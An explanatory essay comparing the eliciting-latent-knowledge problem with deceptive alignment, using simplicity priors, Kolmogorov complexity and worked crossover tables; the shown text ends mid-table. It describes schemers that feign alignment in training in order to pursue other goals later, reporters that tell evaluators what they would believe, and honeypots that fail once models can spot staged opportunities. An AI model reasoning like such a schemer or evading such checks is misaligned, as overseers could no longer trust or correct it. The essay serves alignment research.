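# Honest Reporters and Deceptive Alignment: Comparing the Simplicity, Speed and Counting Arguments

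## Two training problems that the data cannot settle

Eliciting latent knowledge and deceptive alignment are two problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Both arise because developers train a neural network rather than write the program it runs. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps that improve its score on a set of training examples. (The score is called a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better.) Very different programs can earn the same score, so a developer who looks only at the score cannot tell them apart.

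Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a network to report what a model knows. A network trained on human labellers' answers might learn to report the model's knowledge, or to give whatever answer a human would believe. Deceptive alignment poses a similar problem. A model may perform well in training because it has the goal its developers wanted, but a deceptively aligned model does so only because good performance now will help it pursue some other goal later. In both problems, the good and bad candidates can behave identically throughout training, so the outcome depends on what training favours among candidates that score the same.

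### The vault and its two reporters

The standard example of ELK is the SmartVault, an imaginary building from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The vault holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will show if the system carries out the sequence. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage looks good.

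The weakness is that the search selects for good footage, while the owner wants a safe diamond. Some long and incomprehensible sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool any set of sensors. They also thought it would be bad to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

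If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the tampering, its internal computation must represent the tampering somewhere, because the footage depends on it. To extract this information, the developers attach a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the reporter honestly answered "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

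To train the reporter, the developers need questions whose answers they know. They therefore let a weak AI run the vault, because its attempts at tampering are so crude that anyone watching would notice. People label these cases, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The developers hope it will still answer correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

To show how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume a simple model in which the predictor and the human each think with a different Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which, so the values of some nodes can be used to calculate probabilities for the others. The human's net might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a node for every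 point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

One reporter that fits the training data is the direct translator. It converts the values the predictor has computed into values for the nodes in the human's net, so it gives the answer the human ought to believe. In the example, it checks each point in space until it finds the diamond, then answers with the human's option that covers that location. Another reporter that fits the data is the human simulator. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, feeds them into a copy of the human's net, and answers with what a person who had seen the same evidence would conclude.

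While the weak AI runs the vault, the labellers can see everything that matters, so what they believe is true. The translator and the simulator therefore give the same answer to every training question and have the same loss. They disagree when the strong AI finds a form of tampering that no human could spot from the footage. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe, so a search that relies on the simulator again selects plans that fool people.

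None of this shows that the simulator is the likely result. Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for one plausible case where it fails. A single such case, even a rare one, defeats the method. They claim only that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. The Bayes nets are likewise only one way a predictor might work, and a real predictor would be messier. The breaker must, however, find a case where the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a plain question about the physical world even though the predictor clearly has the right information, which rules out disputes about what a model "really" knows.

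The same two candidates appear in work on language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction between translator and simulator to motivate a method that trains a model under many grades of oversight, in the hope that it will behave in deployment as if an ideal evaluator were overseeing it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more everyday example than the vault in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct from labels that an engineer supplies. Although every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

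Friedl and colleagues formalize this worry in a theorem. They call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. They prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some elsewhere, and if the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and it leaves out some of the hardest cases because it assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. The indifference condition may be the most useful part of the theorem, because it means the result does not apply to a training method that favors honest agents among those that perform equally well.

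### Good behaviour for different reasons

The other problem, deceptive alignment, concerns what a model is trying to achieve. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, distinguishes it from ordinary dishonesty. A language model that has repeatedly seen programmers make the same mistake may reproduce it even though it could write the correct code. Hubinger counts that as dishonesty, but it involves no plan. A deceptively aligned model deliberately looks aligned in training so that it can get through and pursue something else afterwards.

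Such a model is also known as a schemer. The word comes from Cotra's 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, which compares the developer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The candidates are saints, who want to help the child, sycophants, who want to please the child whatever the long-run consequences, and schemers, who want the company for themselves. All three can do well in an interview designed by an eight-year-old. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer more strictly, as a model that understands the process that is training it and aims at high reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

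Carlsmith illustrates the logic with a toy example from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others. Developers train a robot to go to place A, but the robot wants to be at place B, and it cares about all five rounds of the task. The developers can modify it only after each of the first two rounds. If it heads for B right away, they will change it, and it will spend the later rounds going to A. If it goes to A twice, its goal survives, and it can go to B three times. A robot that cared only about the current round would have no reason to wait.

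Hubinger's comparison rests on the strong assumption that developers have carried adversarial training so far that only models with a full understanding of the training objective still perform well. Adversarial training involves deliberately searching for situations in which a model goes wrong. For example, researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin exposes that kind of mistake. Under Hubinger's assumption, models that misunderstand the task have already been ruled out. The remaining models all understand it and behave perfectly in training, but for different reasons.

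Hubinger sorts them into three classes, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God looks for people who will follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Similarly, an internally aligned model has the training objective written into it as its own goal. Martin Luther follows the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says, and he has studied it closely to find out. Like him, a corrigibly aligned model has a goal that points to something in its knowledge of the world, roughly "whatever the developers want". Blaise Pascal follows the Bible to stay out of hell, though he would rather do mathematics. A deceptively aligned model likewise cares about something else over the long term, which could be gold coins or anything else, and does what training demands because it expects training to change it otherwise.

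Carlsmith doubts that there is a clear line between the first two classes. A gold coin is also part of a model's knowledge of the world, so a model that values gold coins can just as well be said to "point" at them. In a comment that Carlsmith prints, Hubinger largely concedes this, saying that goals will nearly always be pointers and that the internally aligned model is mostly a teaching device. "The aligned model" can therefore refer to either class with little loss. The important distinction is between the aligned model and the schemer, and both Carlsmith and Hubinger agree that a model's behaviour in training may not reveal which it is.

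### Why better examples do not break the tie

The natural remedy is to add training cases on which the two candidates give different outputs. Christiano and colleagues spend much of their work on this remedy, but it fails.

The simplest proposal is to let a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of and checks only 12, 17 and 90, and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But so does another bad reporter, which simulates a more thorough human who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter gives the same answers as the translator throughout training, and fails only when the strong AI exploits some fact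 about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that resembles human science, even automated science. Given the same amount of computation, the predictor could therefore still use knowledge that the best-informed labeller lacks. Finally, suppose people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts the footage best, found by a search as powerful as gradient descent. That net may contain no node for "diamond", in which case nobody can use it to label questions about diamonds. This is called ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor's concepts do not match human ones.

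So each richer dataset rules out one simulator but leaves a more capable one. The more capable simulator has to do more work, and training may find it less readily than the crude one. Better data could therefore improve the odds of an honest reporter even where it cannot eliminate the dishonest one, because the translator would be competing with the more capable simulator instead of the crude one.

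For deceptive alignment, the corresponding remedy is a honeypot, a staged opportunity for the model to misbehave and apparently get away with it. Hubinger expects honeypots to catch some early schemers but to stop working as models get better at telling staged opportunities from real ones. Once a schemer is caught, further training could remove the deception or make the model more careful about when to act. Hubinger thinks the second is likelier because it is a smaller change. This is a guess about which change gradient descent would find easier, and the talk offers no experiment to support it. The obstacle also differs from the one in the vault, because developers know that defecting is wrong and can label it as such, but may be unable to stage a convincing opportunity for it.

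### What decides between equals

Probability theory gives the common form of the two problems in one line. Write G for the good candidate, B for the bad one and D for the training data. Then

P(G | D) / P(B | D) = ( P(G) / P(B) ) × ( P(D | G) / P(D | B) )

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how much more likely G is than B given everything that happened in training. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how much more likely G was than B before any data. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well G and B account for the data. If G and B fit the data equally well, this ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

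Suppose, for illustration, that the prior favours the human simulator over the direct translator by eight to one. Training on questions that both answer correctly leaves the odds at eight to one, however many questions there are. A single reliable label that contradicts the simulator would shift the odds towards the translator.

Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation. The prior instead stands for everything that makes training favour one model over another that fits the data equally well, which machine-learning researchers call inductive bias. Hubinger explains it with an image classifier trained to sort two shapes, one always blue and the other always red. The network can get a perfect training score by sorting by colour or by shape. Testing it on the same shapes with the colours swapped shows which rule it learned. According to Hubinger, networks consistently go by colour.

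The example goes back to Cotra, whose version has red objects of a single shape called "thneebs". Most people would expect a blue object of the right shape to be a thneeb, but a network would probably pick the red object of the wrong shape. Cotra adds that nobody really knows why colour is easier for gradient descent to find. The training pictures support both rules, so the network is not making a logical error; it has a different inductive bias from humans. A developer could settle the matter by including one blue thneeb in the training set. Developers have no equivalent example for tampering that no human can detect, or for a chance to defect that a clever model takes to be real.

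The classifier shows that inductive bias can be strong and consistent, but not whether it favors an honest model or a dishonest one. Cotra found that opinion was divided on this question. Optimists tended to think that a model which answers all questions honestly would be easier to find, like the red-detector. Pessimists thought that a schemer would be easier to find and that a saint would be harder, like the shape-detector.

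Three kinds of argument are meant to improve on intuition. According to simplicity arguments, training favours the candidate whose algorithm takes fewer bits to specify in the weights. According to speed arguments, it favours the candidate that needs less computation each time it runs. A counting argument uses the number of models of each kind that fit the data to infer which kind training will probably produce.

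All three assume that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, which is an idealisation. Carlsmith points out that a schemer must work out that playing along serves its goal and keep checking for a chance to defect, and this extra thinking could reduce its performance. In ELK, mistakes in human labels would favour the human simulator, since it reproduces them and the translator does not. The prior can decide alone only if the tie is close to exact, because small differences accumulate over many examples. If each training example favoured one candidate by a factor of only 1.001, ten thousand independent examples would favour it by a factor of about 22,000, enough to overturn all but a very lopsided prior.

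A further complication is path dependence, the degree to which the final model depends on the order in which it learned things. When path dependence is high, comparing the length or speed of the two finished models may miss why training produced one rather than the other. The formula still holds, but the prior then has to cover the route training took as well as the final model's properties. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence and analyses both cases separately.

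### How the parts correspond

Friedl and colleagues show that the tie extends beyond questions and answers, since their theorem about reporting follows from a more general result about goals. Suppose that two goals make the same policies optimal on all the training data but lead to very different policies elsewhere, and that the training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training. Then it may output one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. A schemer's goal meets this condition as long as doing what training rewards is the best way to advance that goal.

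Christiano and colleagues had already connected the two problems in 2021, writing that both call for regularizers that favour "an “honest” policy over a different policy that achieves the same loss". A regularizer is a term that developers add to the loss to penalise a property of the model other than its errors, such as its complexity or running time. By adding one, developers try to change the prior odds in the formula. Whether one regularizer could serve both purposes is a separate question.

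| | Honest reporting | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate | Direct translator | Aligned model |
| Bad candidate | Human simulator | Schemer |
| What training scores | Question-answering loss | Reward |
| Where the candidates part | Tampering that no human can detect | A real chance to defect |

The human simulator is an imperfect match for the schemer. It works out what a person would believe about the current question and has no plans for later. That makes it closer to a reward-seeker, a model that pursues a high score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says such a model needs no "unnecessary instrumental reasoning".

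## Simplicity priors: which candidate has the shorter description

Simplicity arguments compare candidates by the length of their shortest descriptions. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs an object. A string that repeats "01" five hundred times has a thousand digits, but a very short program can print it. A typical string of a thousand coin flips has no such pattern, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string.

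A simplicity prior gives an object of complexity K a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The formula matches what would happen if someone wrote programs by flipping a coin for each bit, since the chance of producing one particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). If the good candidate G and the bad candidate B fit the data equally well, the posterior odds become

P(G | D) / P(B | D) = 2^(K(B) − K(G))

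If the good candidate's description is ten bits shorter, the prior favours it by 1,024 to 1.

K depends on the programming language. A diamond detector takes fewer bits to describe in a language with a built-in word for "diamond" than in one that has words only for atoms. However, a program can begin with an interpreter for another language, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of an interpreter, however complex the object is. Computer scientists often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, is not sure that doing so is safe here. If the constant is larger than the difference in K between two candidates, switching languages can change which one is simpler.

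### Three meanings of "simple"

A trained network consists of weights, so it is not obvious what its "description" is. Carlsmith distinguishes three senses in which one network might be called simpler than another.

Re-writing simplicity measures how short the program would be if the network's algorithm were rewritten in a language such as Python. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity, and Hubinger uses this notion, though not always consistently. Parameter simplicity depends on how few of its weights the network needs to encode the algorithm. This is harder to quantify exactly, but it doesn't depend on a choice of programming language. It also gives a reason to expect training to favor simplicity, because an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more of them free for other computation that increases reward. For these reasons, Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity.

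Trivial simplicity just means having a higher prior probability. Suppose that one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and all are equally suspect. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about a half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable and takes more evidence, so it is less simple in this sense. Occam's razor, by contrast, is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard are more likely to be true.

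The distinction matters for schemers because a huge variety of goals could lead to scheming, so training might easily produce a schemer even if no individual schemer has a short description. In that case schemers would be simple only in the trivial sense, and the simplicity argument would reduce to a counting argument.

Occam's razor also gives less support to simplicity in goals than to simplicity in beliefs. A preference for simple patterns helps a network make predictions because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But as Carlsmith notes, unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no true goal for a simple goal to approximate. For reporters, Occam's razor may even favour the wrong candidate, because a human produced the training labels and "this is what a human would say" correctly explains them.

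### Why the translator looks cheaper at first

Christiano and colleagues consider a regularizer that penalises complexity. Common techniques might have this effect, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, or early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail. Since the two reporters perform equally well on the training questions, training would produce whichever had the lower penalty.

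The simulator has to contain the human's entire Bayes net, including every concept and the relationships between them. It also needs an inference procedure to get from the footage to a belief about the diamond, and a way to extract the footage and actions from the predictor's internal state. The translator needs only one function per human concept, which computes that concept's value from the predictor's state. It does not need to represent how the concepts affect one another, because the predictor has already computed what happens in the vault.

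Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for each type of question, or even each question. A translator that only locates diamonds needs just a few concepts, while a simulator with the same task still needs the whole human model, because a person's conclusion about the diamond might depend on beliefs about robbers, cameras or almost anything else.

The counterexample is a predictor with a very large Bayes net. The length of the simulator's description depends on the human's net, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator's description can get longer, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on its length.

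They illustrate this with a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which collections of bodies are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which collections of molecules are bodies. If it represents atoms or fields, the translator needs still more rules. The simulator needs none of these rules because it uses the predicted footage. With enough layers between the predictor's concepts and human ones, the translator becomes longer than the simulator, even if it answers only one question.

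Christiano and colleagues do not think this example is very realistic, and they note that it cannot go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But other mismatches could have the same effect. A predictor might forecast events using unfamiliar principles of sociology that do not refer to individual beliefs, and a translator would then have to recover those beliefs from the principles. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing networks, whose inner workings look complicated.

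The translator's description gets longer when the predictor uses more kinds of structure that humans have no concept for. A model of low-level physics might have a node for every atom, but the atoms all obey the same laws, and a rule for recognising a diamond in one place works everywhere else. Doubling the size of the room would double the number of nodes while adding almost nothing to the translator's description. So a predictor could grow enormously without changing which candidate is shorter, if it grew by repeating things the translator already covers.

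### When the simulator is cheaper from the start

The simulator may have a short description even before the predictor grows. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021), which predates the work on the vault, Christiano considers a model that watches a few days of video and answers questions about the future, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To do this well, the model has to predict people, including those who label its training data. A simulator can therefore use the human model that the world model already contains, and only needs to add a pointer to the answers that will end up in the training set.

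The honest model needs rules for expressing its knowledge in natural language. Much of the meaning of natural language is arbitrary and cannot be compressed, so these rules may take many bits. Christiano gives an example in which honest output adds 10,000 bits to a trillion-bit world model, while a simulator adds 1,000. With these figures, the simulator has the shorter description no matter how simple the predictor's concepts are.

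The two analyses differ on whether the simulator needs its own human model. A predictor that only models a vault might contain little information about how people form beliefs, whereas a language model trained on human writing contains a great deal. The initial advantage that Christiano and colleagues give the translator is therefore least convincing for language models, which are the models developers are most likely to question in words.

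Christiano's follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), takes the case where the AI has no other use for a model of humans. Let ω be the observations, such as the footage. The human has a set of possible histories of the world s, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. The AI has its own versions, s′, P′ and O′. A map c converts the AI's histories into human ones, for example by grouping small parts into whole objects. The two ways of answering a question q are then

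honest answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

simulated answer = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

These formulas describe the direct translator and the human simulator. P(s | O(s) = ω) is what the human would believe after seeing the observations ω. Both reporters need the function Answer, which puts beliefs into words, so the direct translator has the longer description if c takes more bits to specify than P and O together.

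P and O may have shorter descriptions than they seem to, because the human and the AI are modelling the same world, so the AI's model narrows down what the human's could be. We can then arrive at the human's model either by specifying the map c, which together with the AI's model mostly determines it, or by searching directly for a simple model that is consistent with the AI's. Christiano suspects the direct search is more efficient. People may well have learned their model by looking for simple theories that predict well, in which case a simplicity prior is close to the ideal code for it. There is no particular reason to expect a map picked at random to do as well.

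Christiano writes that "the whole argument feels kind of shaky". The correspondence might be simple, or c might save at least as many bits as it adds by making the human easier to specify. The argument needs worked examples of AI models and human models, which Christiano leaves for later.

### Why the schemer's goal can stay short

For deceptive alignment, Hubinger makes the comparison in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* by dividing a model into three parts:

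K(model) = K(world model) + K(optimization procedure) + K(objective)

The world model is the information a model has about the world. The optimization procedure finds ways to achieve a goal, and the objective is that goal. Hubinger does not expect real networks to divide neatly into these three parts, but thinks that conclusions drawn from this division will generalise.

Every candidate has to understand the world and carry out a wide range of tasks, so Hubinger assumes that they all have essentially the same world model and optimization procedure. These add about the same length to each description, so the comparison depends only on the objective. An internally aligned model has to specify the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned model has to specify a pointer that picks out the right thing in every training situation. The pointer has a shorter description than the full objective,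 but it still gets harder to specify as the objective gets more complicated. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, and the simplest might be something like having as many paperclips as possible.

If developers make the training objective more complex, the aligned model's description gets longer and the schemer's stays about the same. Hubinger concludes that the schemer will be simpler once the objective is complex enough.

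A schemer can satisfy a complicated objective without having a description of it as its goal, because each time it runs, it works out what training rewards. Hubinger gave this explanation in response to an audience member's objection. The result exists in the schemer's activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it processes an input, so its weights do not need to store it. The extra reasoning takes computation, but a simplicity prior does not penalize computation.

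Hubinger compares only the simplest member of each class. This is a reasonable shortcut under a 2^(−K) weighting, because a model whose description is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. The shortcut fails if a class has very many members whose descriptions are only slightly longer than the shortest.

The argument is weaker when the training objective is simple. Carlsmith observes that discussions of scheming often assume an objective as complicated as human values, but a developer might train for something like collecting gold coins during a single attempt at a task. Hubinger and co-authors suggest that minimising errors in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If so, an aligned model's objective would put it at little or no disadvantage on simplicity.

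Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favours simple goals and the route it takes does not matter, it should produce a schemer with an extremely simple goal, whether or not that goal has anything to do with training. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about schemers the goal grows out of training, such as wanting gold things forever. Such goals might be simpler for the model to pursue because their concepts come up often in training, but the training objective comes up constantly, so this would help the aligned model as well.

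A schemer plays along so that its goal will survive training, which raises a related difficulty. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a schemer whose goal is not already the simplest will lose it anyway, and may have no reason to play along.

### A fixed cost against a growing one

In both arguments, the bad candidate's description has a fixed length of F bits, while the good candidate's grows by b bits for each unit of some quantity n. The good candidate's description is shorter when n is below F/b, and the bad candidate's is shorter when n is above it.

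The figures below are invented to show the pattern. The human simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe, and the direct translator takes 100 bits per unit of predictor size. The schemer's objective takes 1,000 bits, and the aligned model's objective takes 10 bits per unit of complexity in what developers train for. In each pair, the two descriptions are equally long at 100 units, and above that the human simulator and the schemer's objective have the shorter descriptions.

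| Predictor size, or complexity of training objective | Human simulator (bits) | Direct translator (bits) | Schemer's objective (bits) | Aligned objective (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the simulator can reuse a human model from the predictor and takes only 1,000 bits to describe, its description is as long as the translator's at a predictor size of 10 instead of 100.

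The reversal is abrupt under an exact 2^(−K) prior. At a predictor size of 99, the translator is 100 bits shorter, so the prior favours it by about 10^30 to 1, while at 101 the prior favours the simulator by the same factor. The reversal is surely less abrupt in real training, but the calculation shows why a prior that works well on small predictors could fail badly on slightly larger ones.

This form of argument partly avoids the problem of choosing a programming language. If the translator's description grows without limit in one language, it does so in every language, because switching languages adds or removes at most a constant number of bits. But switching can move the crossover. Suppose that translating between two languages takes an interpreter of 2,000 bits in either direction. In the new language, the simulator's description might be anywhere from 8,000 to 12,000 bits long, and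 the translator's might be up to 2,000 bits longer or shorter than before. The crossover could then fall anywhere between 60 and 140. So the argument can show that the bad candidate eventually has the shorter description, but not whether a particular model is already past that point.

### What grows, and who controls it

For the reporter, n measures how far the predictor's concepts have moved from human ones. Developers do not choose this distance directly, but it may grow as they train more capable predictors, and they would have to give up some capability to prevent that. For schemers, n measures the complexity of the training objective, which developers do choose. They could train a much more capable model on the same simple objective, and Hubinger's argument would give no reason to expect its aligned version to become relatively more complex.

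A better world model may even help the aligned candidate. Carlsmith argues that every capable model must already represent the training objective somewhere in its world model, including the schemer, which has to know what gets rewarded in training in order to play along. The aligned model therefore needs only the extra bits that turn a concept it already has into a goal. If a goal is something like a pointer, pointing at a complicated concept may take hardly more bits than pointing at a simple one. Some goals might still take fewer bits than others, and the schemer's goal can come from a larger set, but Carlsmith suspects that the difference is very small.

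This reply does not transfer easily to the reporter. Training forces a schemer to work out what its developers reward, but nothing forces a predictor of camera footage to have a concept of a diamond. The translator can stay short if the predictor has that concept, because it only has to point to it. Otherwise, the translator has to build the concept out of whatever the predictor uses instead, and this construction is the part of the translator that grows. The growth premise is therefore stronger for reporters than for schemers, at least when the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours.

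### Can the translator outgrow the predictor?

A translator that becomes more complex as the predictor does might still be small compared with the predictor. Researchers have disagreed about whether the translator's growth is limited in this way, mainly when discussing how much computation it needs. A limit on its description length would matter for similar reasons.

The case for a limit uses a strict definition of knowledge, under which the predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to get a lower loss. Everything the predictor knows therefore affects its predictions. The translator might then need to be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses this knowledge, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model. If so, training the predictor and translator together would not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

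The objection is that people will ask about things the predictor's state implies but does not contain. For example, a predictor might represent the location of the diamond and the position of the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside the walls. The reporter then has to work that out itself, which is easy here, but other questions could require arbitrarily long computations. The strict definition may also exclude the facts that matter most. Once a screen covers the camera, what happens behind it may no longer affect the footage, so the predictor might not count as knowing whether the diamond is still there.

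One compromise is to define knowledge by how hard it is to extract. An answer counts as known at level L if some program can reliably compute it from the predictor's state, where the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time is less than L. Developers could then demand honest answers only up to a chosen level. This limits how hard any single answer can be to extract, but a reporter that must answer an unlimited range of questions could still be arbitrarily complex.

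Even if the translator's description length is limited relative to the predictor's, a complexity penalty can still favor the simulator. Suppose the translator never needs more than 0.1 per cent of the predictor's description length. For a predictor of a trillion bits, the translator could still take a billion bits, while the simulator in the table takes only 10,000. A relative limit would help developers who want to know whether they can find the translator at all. To make the translator the simpler candidate, they would need a limit that stays below the description length of the human simulator.

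### Is the simulator's cost really fixed?

The other way to make the penalty work is to make the simulator more complex, for example by giving the labellers AI assistants that it must also imitate. As developers use more computation to improve the predictor, they can also give the labellers better assistants, so the simulator's complexity might rise along with the translator's.

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* includes a version of this idea in which a more careful labelling process corrects some of the mistakes of a simple one. A model cannot easily contain a copy of another model as large as itself, so it would need some trick to simulate the careful process, such as working out the equilibrium of a game between several such models. Christiano doubts that the trick would take a huge number of bits. He supposes for illustration that simulating the simple process takes 1,000 bits,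 simulating the careful one takes 2,000, and the honest model takes 10,000.

Assistants could also collect better evidence by designing new sensors. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano worries that this work may not keep getting more complex as the assistants improve, because even a very capable assistant might do little more than build smaller and smaller cameras. A simulator could also leave out the details of the assistants' work and treat them as copies of itself. Christiano guesses that this approach will either succeed completely, by producing sensors that no attacker can fool, or give the honest reporter only a modest, constant advantage.

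Another reason to doubt that assistants add much is that they may share most of their weights with the predictor. The simulator could then reuse those weights, so most of the assistants' complexity would not lengthen its description. In that case, better labelling would move the crossover to a larger predictor without removing it.

### The cost of the machinery

Hubinger includes no description length for scheming itself. Carlsmith objects that the schemer's extra reasoning might need weights of its own. This objection is strongest if the model is "messy", with its pursuit of goals spread across many special-purpose habits. It is weaker if the model has a single general planner, as in Hubinger's picture, because the planner can find scheming the same way it finds other plans.

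If scheming took another 500 bits in the table above, the schemer's description would be 1,500 bits long and the crossover would move from 100 to 150. There would still be a crossover, because the extra length does not depend on the training objective. But suppose Carlsmith is also right about pointers, and the description of the aligned objective levels off at 1,200 bits. The aligned model would then have the shorter description however complex the training objective became. When neither description keeps growing, a small fixed addition can decide which is shorter, as the extra 500 bits do here.

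The simulator's inference procedure likewise adds a fixed amount to the length of the bad candidate's description. Christiano and colleagues count it, whereas Hubinger leaves out the schemer's machinery, which is part of why the schemer looks better than the simulator. If each candidate's description must include all of its own machinery, both the simulator and the schemer start at a disadvantage. If candidates can reuse whatever the rest of the network already contains, the schemer's planning adds no length, and the simulator's inference and model of humans may add none either.

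There is still some reason to treat the schemer and the simulator differently. Ordinary tasks already require a capable agent to make plans in which one step serves a later goal, so training builds most of what a schemer needs whether or not the model schemes. A predictor, by contrast, only has to do inference in its own Bayes net, and the methods it learns might be too specialised to work on a human's Bayes net. The simulator would then need its own inference methods, unless the predictor already models how people think.

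## How many bits separate the candidates

A simplicity argument depends on how much shorter the schemer's description is than the aligned model's. If it is only slightly shorter, and training barely responds to differences of that size, then something else will determine which model training produces, such as speed, the order in which the model learned things, or a slight difference in performance. Carlsmith roughly estimates this difference in length and concludes that it is probably very small. Whether that is reassuring depends on how a difference in length affects the probability that training produces each model.

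### From a million parameters to fifty

Suppose a network has a trillion parameters (weights) and uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Carlsmith considers 10,000 a cautious figure, since an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. Each concept would then take at most a million parameters on average. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, the schemer would save at most 999,999 parameters by not having honesty as its goal, or about a millionth of the network.

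The million is an average, so honesty could take more if other concepts take less. But this hardly matters if both candidates already have the concept and the aligned model needs only a pointer to it. Carlsmith's example is wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, which may take more parameters to represent than pleasure does. Once a model has both concepts, though, it is hard to see why "go for that" should take more parameters when "that" is wabi-sabi than when it is pleasure.

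One possible reason is that a model stores its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simplest first. Pleasure might be entry 15 and wabi-sabi entry 125,355, so a pointer to wabi-sabi would need 17 binary digits instead of 4. Carlsmith thinks the best simplicity argument for schemers has this form. If the training objective is entry 12,634 and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred entries, the schemer's pointer is at least 7 binary digits shorter. Anyone making this argument still has to explain why a real network would make some concepts easier to point at than others, and why schemers' goals would be among them.

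The database also gives an upper limit on the difference. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts (about a quadrillion) that could serve as goals. Each could have its own 50-digit binary address, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. If the pointer to the aligned model's goal is about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, the aligned model needs at most 50 more parameters than the schemer. Carlsmith points out that this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

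The actual gap could be smaller than this limit, or zero. If every concept had a 50-digit address, the schemer's pointer would be as long as the aligned model's. The schemer gains only if some concepts have shorter addresses and its goal is one of them. An efficient encoding would give the shortest addresses to the concepts the model uses most, and a model in training constantly uses the concept of what training rewards.

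### A small share of the network, a large factor in the odds

Under a strict 2^(−K) prior, the relative odds of two candidates depend only on the difference in their description lengths. Counting one parameter per bit, a 50-bit advantage is a negligible share of a trillion parameters, but it multiplies the odds by 2^50, or about 10^15. The table uses the same conversion to give the share of parameters and the change in odds for several gaps.

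| Gap in description length | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds under a 2^(−K) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 billion | 1,024 to 1 |
| 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion | about 10^15 to 1 |
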